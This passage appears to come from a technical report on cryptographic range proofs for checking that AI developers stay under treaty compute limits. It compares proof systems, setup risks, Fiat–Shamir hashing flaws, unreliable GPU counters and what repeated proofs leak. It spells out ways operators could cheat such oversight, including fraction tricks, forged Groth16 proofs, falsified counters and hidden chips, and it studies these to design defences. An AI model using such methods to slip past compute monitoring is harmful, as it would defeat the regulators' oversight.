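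The verifier checks random positions to make sure that the committed list is close to the values of such a polynomial. If the list differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of positions, each check misses the difference with probability at most 1 − δ. A larger δ therefore requires fewer checks, but the security argument has to hold at that δ. The prover saves space by testing a random combination of many lists instead of each list separately. A *proximity gap* theorem guarantees that one bad list almost always makes the combination bad too.

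Mathematicians have proved such theorems for δ up to 1 − √ρ, known as the Johnson bound. Many designers assumed that the theorems also hold almost up to 1 − ρ. The number of checks a proof needs depends on which bound its design uses.

| For ρ = 1/4 and 128-bit security | Assumed bound | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest δ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that one check misses | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Number of checks | 64 | 128 |
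| Hashes sent for one tree | about 25 kB | about 49 kB |

These sizes are rough. Paths share some of their hashes, which saves space, but a real proof has several trees.

In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the assumption, and two other papers in the same week also found parameters at which it fails. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) proved in detail that it fails for a family of codes over prime fields, at distances slightly below 1 − ρ. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) described attacks that affect settings used in practice, where the code's values come from a small field and the challenges come from an extension of it.

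zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to fully proven parameters roughly doubles proof size and verifier time, while moving to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted adds only 2% to 3%. Proving time hardly changes in either case, because it depends on the rate of the code rather than the number of checks.

The range between the Johnson bound and the refuted region is still open. As of August 2026, deployed systems had their full 128-bit security only if the remaining conjectures were true, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). The foundation launched a public contest in which AI agents try to raise the proven security of one such problem, and the proof checker Lean verifies every entry.

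Below the Johnson bound, the classical theorems allow an error of about n/q for a list of n values in a field of q elements. For 4,096 values in the 124-bit extension of BabyBear, this is 1 in 2^112. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) combines the lists slightly differently and reduces this error to about 1/q, or 1 in 2^124 here.

The proven setting is the sensible choice for a regulator. It adds about 25 kilobytes to each proof, which is negligible at a few proofs a quarter, and no one would have to justify to a treaty partner a compliance proof that depends on an unproven conjecture.

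### Sums of squares: Sharp

An integer is the sum of four squares exactly when it is not negative. A developer could show that a margin of 11 is not negative by committing to 3, 1, 1 and 0 and proving that their squares add up to 11. The proof takes the same few steps for a 128-bit number as for an 8-bit one.

The argument fails when numbers wrap around. For example, modulo 101, −1 is the same as 100, which is 10², so the prover also has to show that the numbers it squares are small. Early constructions instead used groups whose size nobody knows, so that a commitment fixes an actual integer, but they usually required a trusted setup.

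Sharp, published in 2022, works with ordinary Pedersen commitments, but a dishonest prover can use fractions. Modulo 101, for example, 51 acts as 1/2, because 2 · 51 = 102 ≡ 1. Sharp's main versions show only that the committed number equals a fraction that lies in the range and has a fairly small numerator and denominator. Christ and colleagues call this relaxed soundness and consider it sufficient for anonymous credentials but only for some of the proofs in confidential payments.

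If the operator produces the readings, it could use fractions to hide compute. Suppose arithmetic is modulo 101 and each reading must lie between 0 and 16. The operator commits to 51, which acts as 1/2, and to 40, which acts as 19/3. Both fractions are in range, but 51 + 40 = 91, which is −10 modulo 101, so the two readings cancel 10 units of real use. In a group with 2^256 elements, the operator would need more fractions or larger denominators to make the numbers wrap around, but it has a whole fleet of readings to choose from.

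This trick doesn't work on a margin M computed from trusted chips' readings, because M is a whole number of limited size. If M also equals a fraction a/b in the group, then a and b·M leave the same remainder modulo p. When a, b and M are all far smaller than p, nothing wraps around, so a equals b·M exactly and M can't be negative. Sharp would therefore suit the final limit check, as long as its parameters kept these numbers small enough.

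Wang and colleagues also object that Sharp picks its challenges from a much smaller set than Bulletproofs do. This keeps numbers small but gives a cheating prover a better chance of guessing a challenge. The prover can repeat the protocol to make up for this. A version of Sharp with full soundness adds a commitment in an RSA group, which requires a trusted setup that Sharp otherwise avoids. Its 64-bit proof is 793 bytes, larger than a Bulletproof.

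### Hash chains: HashWires

HashWires uses only a hash function, H. To commit to a number z, the prover picks a random value r and applies H to it z times. This method naturally proves that a number is *at least* some threshold, so a chip would commit to its unused compute rather than its total.

Suppose a counter has a maximum of 31 and the chip has used 4 units, so 27 are unused. The chip hashes r 27 times and signs the result. If the limit is 15, at least 16 units must be unused. The developer hashes r 11 times and sends the result to the regulator, who hashes it another 16 times and compares the outcome with the signed commitment. If the chip had used 20 units, only 11 would be unused, and the developer would have to reverse the hash to find a value 5 steps before r.

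A single chain for a 64-bit number would be too long to compute, so HashWires splits the number into digits and gives each its own short chain. In base 16, each chain has at most 15 steps. Comparing only digit by digit would fail for 27 and 19, because 27 is larger but its last digit is smaller. HashWires therefore prepares a short list of numbers in advance, which for 27 in base 10 is 27 and 19. For any threshold up to 27, at least one number on the list has every digit at least as large as the threshold's.

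The proof is sound only if whoever made the commitment was honest. An operator that made its own commitment could start with a longer chain and claim more unused compute than it had.

A chip could be that honest issuer. It already has this role when it signs Pedersen commitments to its readings, and hashing takes less computation than a Pedersen commitment. Either way, the regulator would have to trust the chip's counter, firmware and signing key.

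The main problem with hash chains is that nobody can combine two of them into a commitment to the sum of their readings. A regulator with signed chains from 100,000 chips could therefore check only a separate cap for each chip. Dividing 10^25 FLOP equally would give each chip 10^20, or about 28 hours at an H100's peak speed, and a busy chip could not use an idle chip's allowance. One trusted device could add up the readings first and commit to the total, but it could also compare the total with the limit directly. HashWires would then be useful only if governments set the limit later or had different limits.

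### Who could forge a proof after a bad setup?

| Construction | Setup | Who could forge if a setup secret survived? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs, Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs++ | Transparent | No secret exists | Discrete logarithms |
| Sharp, main versions | Transparent | No secret exists | Discrete logarithms |
| Sharp, RSA version | Trusted | Anyone who knows the factors of the RSA modulus | Discrete logarithms and RSA |
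| BFGW with KZG, DeKART and cq | Trusted, reusable | Anyone who knows τ | Pairings |
| Groth16 | Trusted, partly new for each circuit | Anyone who knows the secret from either stage | Pairings |
| HashWires | None | No setup secret, but the issuer's signing key plays a similar role | Hashes |
| Hash-based SNARKs | Transparent | No secret exists | Hashes |
| Lattice-based range proofs | Transparent | No secret exists | Lattice problems |

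The constructions in the "pairings" rows also depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, since an attacker who can compute them on a pairing curve can break the system. Christ and colleagues list Sharp as transparent in one place and among the trusted-setup constructions in another, probably because it has versions of both kinds.

A developer who obtained a setup secret could forge a Groth16 proof that a total far above the limit was below it, and the regulator couldn't tell the forgery from a real proof. The secret would not reveal anyone's total, however, as long as the parameters were correctly formed.

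The danger therefore depends on who relies on the proof. A single national regulator could run the setup alone and destroy the secret. It has no reason to cheat, since only the regulator needs protection from forgery, but a thief or a corrupt employee could still pass the secret to a developer. In a treaty, every party needs that protection, so none would let another run the setup alone.

Another drawback of Groth16 is that part of its setup is specific to the circuit, so a regulator who fixed a mistake in the circuit or adopted a new signature scheme would need another ceremony. Changing the limit wouldn't require one if the limit is a public input. KZG parameters work for any circuit or range up to a maximum size. Christ and colleagues mention that Ethereum has already held a KZG ceremony, whose parameters others can reuse.

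Lattice-based proofs are also meant to withstand quantum computers, but they are long. Christ and colleagues list 5,900 bytes for the shortest proof for a 32-bit range and 93,000 bytes for another scheme's proof for a 64-bit range.

### Attacks on discrete logarithms

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a practical attack on the ordinary elliptic curves used by Bulletproofs. On 6 December, however, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that the pairing curve BN254 is insecure even against attackers without a quantum computer, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). One of the researchers, Justin Drake, said that well-resourced attackers could break BN254 and that a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. CoinLab found no report of a theft. *Ethereum Foundation says widely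 used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself safe.

Groth16 on BN254, the default in Circom, is no longer acceptable for compliance proofs. A state that wanted to break a compute treaty would have the resources to compute the setup secret from the public parameters, even after an honest ceremony, and could then forge as many proofs as it liked.

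BN254 is less secure than its designers intended. Zellic's *BN254 security level* puts it at about 102 bits of security instead of 128, and notes that Zcash moved to BLS12-381 for that reason. The weakness comes from the curve's pairing, which turns a discrete logarithm on the curve into one in an ordinary finite field, where faster methods exist. BLS12-381 uses a larger field to make this attack harder. Curves such as ristretto255 have no efficient pairing, so the attack doesn't work on them.

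It is less clear whether ordinary elliptic curves will stay safe. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but recommended moving quickly to new algorithms.

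Quantum computers are much further from a practical attack. Project Eleven (2026) announced in April that the largest public demonstration on an elliptic curve had broken a 15-bit key. Keys on the curves used in practice are around 256 bits.

Protecting a compute limit from a developer who can compute discrete logarithms would take more than replacing Bulletproofs with a hash-based SNARK. If the chips sign Pedersen commitments, such a developer can open the product of the commitments to any total, then give a valid hash-based proof about that false total. The commitments have to be hash-based too, so the verifier can no longer add them up. The chips' signatures would also need replacing, since most common schemes use RSA or elliptic curves.

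A chip could prepare for this by signing two commitments to each reading, one Pedersen and one hash-based. The verifier would use the Pedersen commitments as long as discrete logarithms remained hard to compute. If an attack appeared, the developer could still prove its past totals from the hashes. The hash-based commitment would add about 32 bytes per reading, or 3.2 megabytes for one reading from each of 100,000 chips.

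### One total from chip-signed commitments

When trusted chips sign Pedersen commitments to their readings, the best choice is a single Bulletproof on the margin between the total and the limit. The proof is 675 bytes, verifies in a few milliseconds, and needs no trusted setup or circuit.

Sharp would save 286 bytes and perhaps two milliseconds. It is sound enough here, but the regulator would have to check an extra argument about fractions to confirm that. Groth16 would save 483 bytes but require a trusted setup and a circuit to open the commitment. Bulletproofs+ or Bulletproofs++ would be a reasonable alternative with a well-reviewed library. Monero has used Bulletproofs+ since 2022, which is better evidence of reliability than a faster benchmark.

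### A thousand operator-made commitments

Operator-made commitments need a range proof for every reading. HashWires and Sharp's main versions are unsuitable, since a dishonest operator could cheat with either.

Bulletproofs aggregated in groups of 16 counters and checked as a batch suit a regulator best. For 1,024 counters, the proofs take up 59 kilobytes, and checking them would take about a tenth of a second at the speeds Bünz and colleagues measured. If one reading is out of range, the regulator can narrow the fault to a group of 16 and ask for a separate proof for each counter in it.

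DeKART's smaller total size and faster verification would justify a trusted setup for an operator who files many such proofs a day. For a quarterly report, DeKART saves only 87 kilobytes, including the commitments, and a fraction of a second of verification time.

Separate commitments would also be convenient for an inspector. The operator can open the commitment for one chip, and the inspector can compare the opened reading with that chip's counter. With DeKART, the operator would need an additional proof that that reading is the one in the combined commitment.

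### A total proved together with signature checks

A developer that wants to hide how many chips it has and which of them reported needs a SNARK that also checks the signatures. Even with a signature scheme designed for circuits, checking a thousand signatures would take several million constraints.

Groth16 on BLS12-381 would still give a 192-byte proof that takes a few milliseconds to verify. It is the right choice if a blockchain has to store and check the proof. Otherwise, a hash-based SNARK with proven parameters is safer. Its proof may be a few hundred kilobytes, but it needs no trusted setup, and with hash-based commitments and suitable signatures it would remain secure if discrete logarithms were broken.

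The developer should first consider whether the chip count needs to be secret. If it doesn't, the verifier can check 100,000 ordinary signatures outside the proof in seconds, and a Bulletproof can cover the margin.

### Should a regulator care about bytes and milliseconds?

Suppose a regulator checks ten proofs a quarter, or 40 a year. A year's proofs would take up about 8 kilobytes with Groth16, 27 kilobytes with Bulletproofs, and 12 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs, with hash-based proofs of 300 kilobytes each. Verifying all 40 would take less than a quarter of a second of computing time even with BFGW, the slowest to verify in the benchmarks of Christ and colleagues.

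Mistakes in the software could do far more damage. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) describe a critical flaw that their AI auditor found in OpenVM, a leading system for proving that programs ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could forge any pairing equation. The core proof system was sound, and the flaw affected only programs that used the library, but a compliance proof that relied on that library would have been worthless. OpenVM's developers have since fixed the flaw.

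Simpler constructions have fewer places for errors. To audit a Bulletproof, the regulator reviews the verifier's program, the hashing of the public statement and the way the fixed elements were generated. For Groth16, it also has to review the circuit and the record of the setup ceremony, and check that the published parameters belong to that circuit. A hash-based SNARK needs no ceremony, but the regulator still has to review the circuit and confirm that the number of random checks matches a proven bound. Because verification takes so little computation, the regulator could run two independently written verifiers on every proof and investigate any disagreement.

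Setup and auditability should therefore come first at this scale. Performance matters more when a small device on the chip makes the proof, when a million chips report every hour, or when a blockchain charges for storage.

The BN254 warning is a reason to also consider how easily the regulator can replace a broken construction. Tornado Cash cannot change its contracts, so its users can only withdraw their money. A regulator can ask for a different kind of proof next quarter, but only if the commitments support it. The proof system runs on servers and is easy to update, but the commitment format may be fixed in the firmware of hundreds of thousands of chips, so the regulator should examine the format most closely before the chips ship.

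## What must hold for an accepted proof to mean the limit was kept?

When a verifier accepts a range proof, it knows that a committed number is no higher than some public number. To conclude that the developer kept to the limit, it also has to know that the proof is about this limit and this period, and that the committed number is the compute the chips really used. (It also needs range checks that rule out negative readings and, for some constructions, a setup whose secret nobody kept.)

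### What the hash has to cover

Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the hash in the Fiat–Shamir transform must include all public values in the statement and all public values the prover computes for the proof. In a Bulletproof, the computed values are A, S, T1 and T2, the three numbers that follow them, and the L and R of every round.

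The proof's equations do not specify the unit, year or company that the statement refers to. Multiplying commitments works the same way whether the values are in FLOP, cycles or cents, and the result does not identify the year or the company. The simplest way to attach this information to the proof is to include it in the data hashed for the proof.

| Value in the hash | What it prevents |
|---|---|
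| Commitment to the total, and the limit | Choosing either one to fit a proof made beforehand |
| Unit | Passing off a count in units of 10^12 FLOP as one in units of 10^9 |
| Bit width | Passing off a proof for a wide range as one for a narrow range |
| Period and list of chips | Submitting last quarter's proof again |
| Developer's identity | Submitting another developer's commitment and proof |
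| Verifier's nonce (a random number used once) | Submitting a proof made before the verifier asked for it |

The original Bulletproofs paper mistakenly recommended a hash that left out some of the public values. MITRE's *CVE-2022-29566* (2022) records the flaw in the public list of software vulnerabilities. According to Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023), the mistake went uncorrected for more than four years. Bünz and colleagues corrected their description after Trail of Bits told them about it. The company had found flaws of this kind in seven code repositories for several proof systems, and later found one in a working cryptocurrency.

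OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports the same problem in six newer systems for proving that a program ran correctly, which did not always hash their public claims before generating challenges. A draft internet standard, IETF's *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025), may help. It has separate fields for the protocol, the statement and the context, such as a timestamp, and a regulator could put the period and the nonce in the context field. The November 2026 version (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is still a draft.

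A true proof about a fixed commitment stays true, so reusing it does harm only if the verifier mistakes it for a proof about something else. Gopalakrishna's gateway for trading agents prevents this by issuing a new nonce for each request. The prover hashes the nonce together with the order's reference, the rule version and the identities of both agents. In tests, the gateway rejected valid proofs resubmitted with a different nonce, order or rule version.

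Under a treaty, each government could publish its own random number, and the developer could hash them all into one proof. Each government would then know that the developer made the proof after that government published its number.

### Who sets the limit and the bit width

The verifier must take the limit and the bit width from its own records. If it read them from the developer's file, the developer could raise the limit or widen the range. On ristretto255, which has just over 2^252 elements, a 253-bit range would include every possible value, so even a negative margin (a total above the limit) would pass.

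Gopalakrishna makes the same point about trading rules, since a compromised agent that could define its own rule would register a loose cap. In the gateway, a governance team signs each rule, including its cap, unit and bit width. The gateway checks the signature when the team publishes the rule and whenever it reads the rule. A regulator could sign a short file with the cap, unit and bit width for each reporting period. If the regulator then changed the limit, proofs made under the old version would fail.

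### The source-integrity gap

Even when the hash covers everything, the committed number may be false, because nothing in the proof ties it to the system that holds the real one. Gopalakrishna calls this the "source-integrity gap".

Speed is a much smaller problem. On one virtual processor core, Gopalakrishna's 32-bit proof was 608 bytes and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to verify. Those figures are for one range statement, and the cap check needs two.

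To narrow the gap, Gopalakrishna uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave can produce an *attestation*, a signed document containing a fingerprint of the program running inside it. The attestation and the range proof each include a hash that depends on the other:

1. The gateway issues one nonce for both.
2. The program in the enclave reads the value and commits to it. It then obtains an attestation that includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order's reference.
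3. The prover includes a hash of the attestation in the Fiat–Shamir hash and makes the range proof.
4. The gateway checks that the attestation is genuine and recent, that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program, that the hashes match, and that the range proof is valid.

Nobody can then combine an old proof with a new attestation, or the reverse.

As of August 2026, Gopalakrishna had tested this only against a mock authority, which is software that signs attestations with a key anyone can derive. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched documents, but not that the arrangement is secure on real hardware.

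An attestation also identifies only the program, not the data it received. Gopalakrishna's remedy is an encrypted connection from the data source into the enclave, so the host cannot alter the data in transit. For a compute total, the source is the counter on the chip. If the counter sent unsigned readings through software the operator controls, an approved program could commit to a false number and still produce a valid attestation and a valid proof.

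Theory also supports signing readings at the source. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory test on a secret molecule. They prove that no method can keep the secret for every claim of this kind. In their counterexample, the verifier can check the claim only by asking the source about the secret itself. If the source signs its answers, however, every such claim has a zero-knowledge proof. Signed counters are therefore enough, provided that the signer signs only true readings and keeps its key private. The result does not rule out a scheme that works with unsigned counters.

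### Counters on today's GPUs

GPUs now in use don't meet that condition, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that software with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. It gives this as background, not as an experimental result. If this is right, an operator could halve every reading before anyone commits to it, and every range proof would still pass. Reliable readings would need new or additional hardware, such as the Interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose.

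Enclaves do not fully solve the problem either. Monfared and colleagues list several published attacks that broke enclaves from Intel and AMD, and cite a cheap attack on Nvidia's enclave, which is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. This weakness is serious under a treaty because a state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings.

Monfared and colleagues instead try to detect GPU use from outside. A challenger sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the GPU is busy with something else. On an Nvidia T4, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion. Another test fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and detects whether the operator has moved that data elsewhere to make room.

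The researchers describe these measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The measurements could help an inspector catch a busy chip that reports itself as idle, but they don't produce a FLOP count to add to a total.

### Chips missing from the list

The total can also be wrong because it leaves out some chips. Suppose the chips on the verifier's list used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer used another 2 × 10^24 on chips that aren't on it. A proof that the committed total is below 10^25 FLOP would be valid, but the developer would have used 1.1 × 10^25.

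In Gopalakrishna's system, the trading venue has to refuse any order without a proof, since a proof can't restrain an agent that can trade without one. A similar rule for compute would require someone to find every chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya expects that checking total training FLOP would not be enough to prevent rival states from developing AI covertly, partly because a total reveals little about what the compute was for. That matters less if the only rule is a compute limit, but hidden workloads would undermine any limit. Cankaya's design therefore records evidence of each workload from the network and includes continuous monitoring of the building, its cabling and the people who enter.

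### Calculating compute from training records

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid chip counters altogether. In their proposal, the developer calculates the FLOP of each training step from the model's declared architecture and proves that the training followed that declaration:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights, along with a maximum number of FLOP.
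2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step and link the hashes into a chain. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves that the results match the hashes and follow the declared procedure.
4. Each proof also updates the running total and checks it against the maximum.

A developer could try to understate its compute by training a larger model, using more data or running more steps than it declared. A larger model would not match the published hashes, extra steps would show up in the network traffic, and extra data would appear in a random sample of the inputs. If the developer used twice the declared data, seven samples would reveal it with 99% probability. If it used 10% more, the auditor would need 49 samples for the same probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate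 that checking compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

Only one of the main figures is a direct measurement.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| 0.5% to 1.5% slowdown from hashing | Estimated for optimised code, from a version that adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
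| 2% to 10% total overhead for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | Estimated from the two rows above |
| 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one full step | Estimated |
| 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | Estimated in June 2026 |

Training has to be repeatable for a rerun to match the hashes, but GPUs normally add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Making training repeatable slowed it by 1.6% with training texts of 2,048 tokens, rising to 8.2% at 8,192. Repeatability is harder to achieve for larger models because they often split single calculations across several GPUs. Making those split calculations repeatable with existing software reduces communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the researchers have only proposed a replacement.

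The date depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which are common in frontier training.

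Even a finished system would check only a sample of steps. If 1% of the steps were false, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about once in 23,000 attempts. But if only one step in 100,000 were false, the same sample would have a 1% chance of including it. One step is a tiny share of the compute, but a developer could use it to swap in weights it had trained elsewhere. The basic protocol also does not prove that the initial weights were random, so a developer could begin with a model from an earlier, uncounted run. Both kinds of cheating require hidden chips or unreported time, so the auditor would still need a complete list of chips.

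Many other proofs of training don't involve a compute total. The public inputs in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) include the model's architecture and an evaluation score, but no FLOP count. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a model reaches a claimed level of performance, where the work required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Such a proof would be equally valid whether the model was trained for a thousand steps or a million.

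### What repeated proofs reveal

Proofs against several limits quickly narrow down the total. Suppose the total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a regulator who has seen a proof that it is below 10^25 keeps asking whether it is below the midpoint of the remaining range. All figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Proposed limit | Can the developer prove it? | What the regulator now knows |
|---|---|---|
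| 5 | Yes | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | No | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | No | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 | Yes | 3.75 to 4.375 |
| 4.0625 | Yes | 3.75 to 4.0625 |

Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers the regulator would know the total to within 10^22 FLOP, or about a quarter of a percent. Refusing to answer would not help a developer that had answered every earlier request, because the regulator would assume that it couldn't make the proof. Even without any requests, a developer that published a proof for 10^26 FLOP but not for 10^25 would lead many readers to conclude that its total was between the two.

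Short reporting periods reveal when the developer used its compute. Suppose a developer used 1, 6, 7 and 2 units in four weeks, for a total of 16. One proof for the month with a limit of 20 shows that the total is between 0 and 20. If the developer instead makes a proof each week, using the lowest cap it can meet out of 2, 5 and 8 units, the caps are 2, 8, 8 and 2. The upper bound is still 20, but the regulator knows that weeks two and three each took more than 5 units, so the total is above 10 and there was probably a large training run in the middle of the month.

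Inspections can reveal even more than proofs. If the chips in a fleet of 100,000 all do about the same work, an inspector who opens the commitments of ten chips can get a good estimate of the total by multiplying their average reading by 100,000. Cankaya's design suggests a way to prevent this. A sealed environment could compare the readings with the counters and release only a pre-agreed result, such as whether they match.

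Information around the proof can leak too. Gopalakrishna points out that observers can still see who asked for which check and when, so a burst of checks reveals trading activity. Similarly, an observer could roughly estimate the compute total from signed commitments from 10,000 H100s over 100 days, before anyone made a range proof. At 20% to 60% of peak speed, the chips would have done between 1.7 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

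A developer can limit what its proofs reveal about its compute total by agreeing in advance to one set of limits and reporting dates and refusing all other requests. A refusal then reveals nothing about the total, because the developer would refuse whatever the total was. The agreement should cover all regulators together, since two that each received a few harmless proofs could combine them to learn more.
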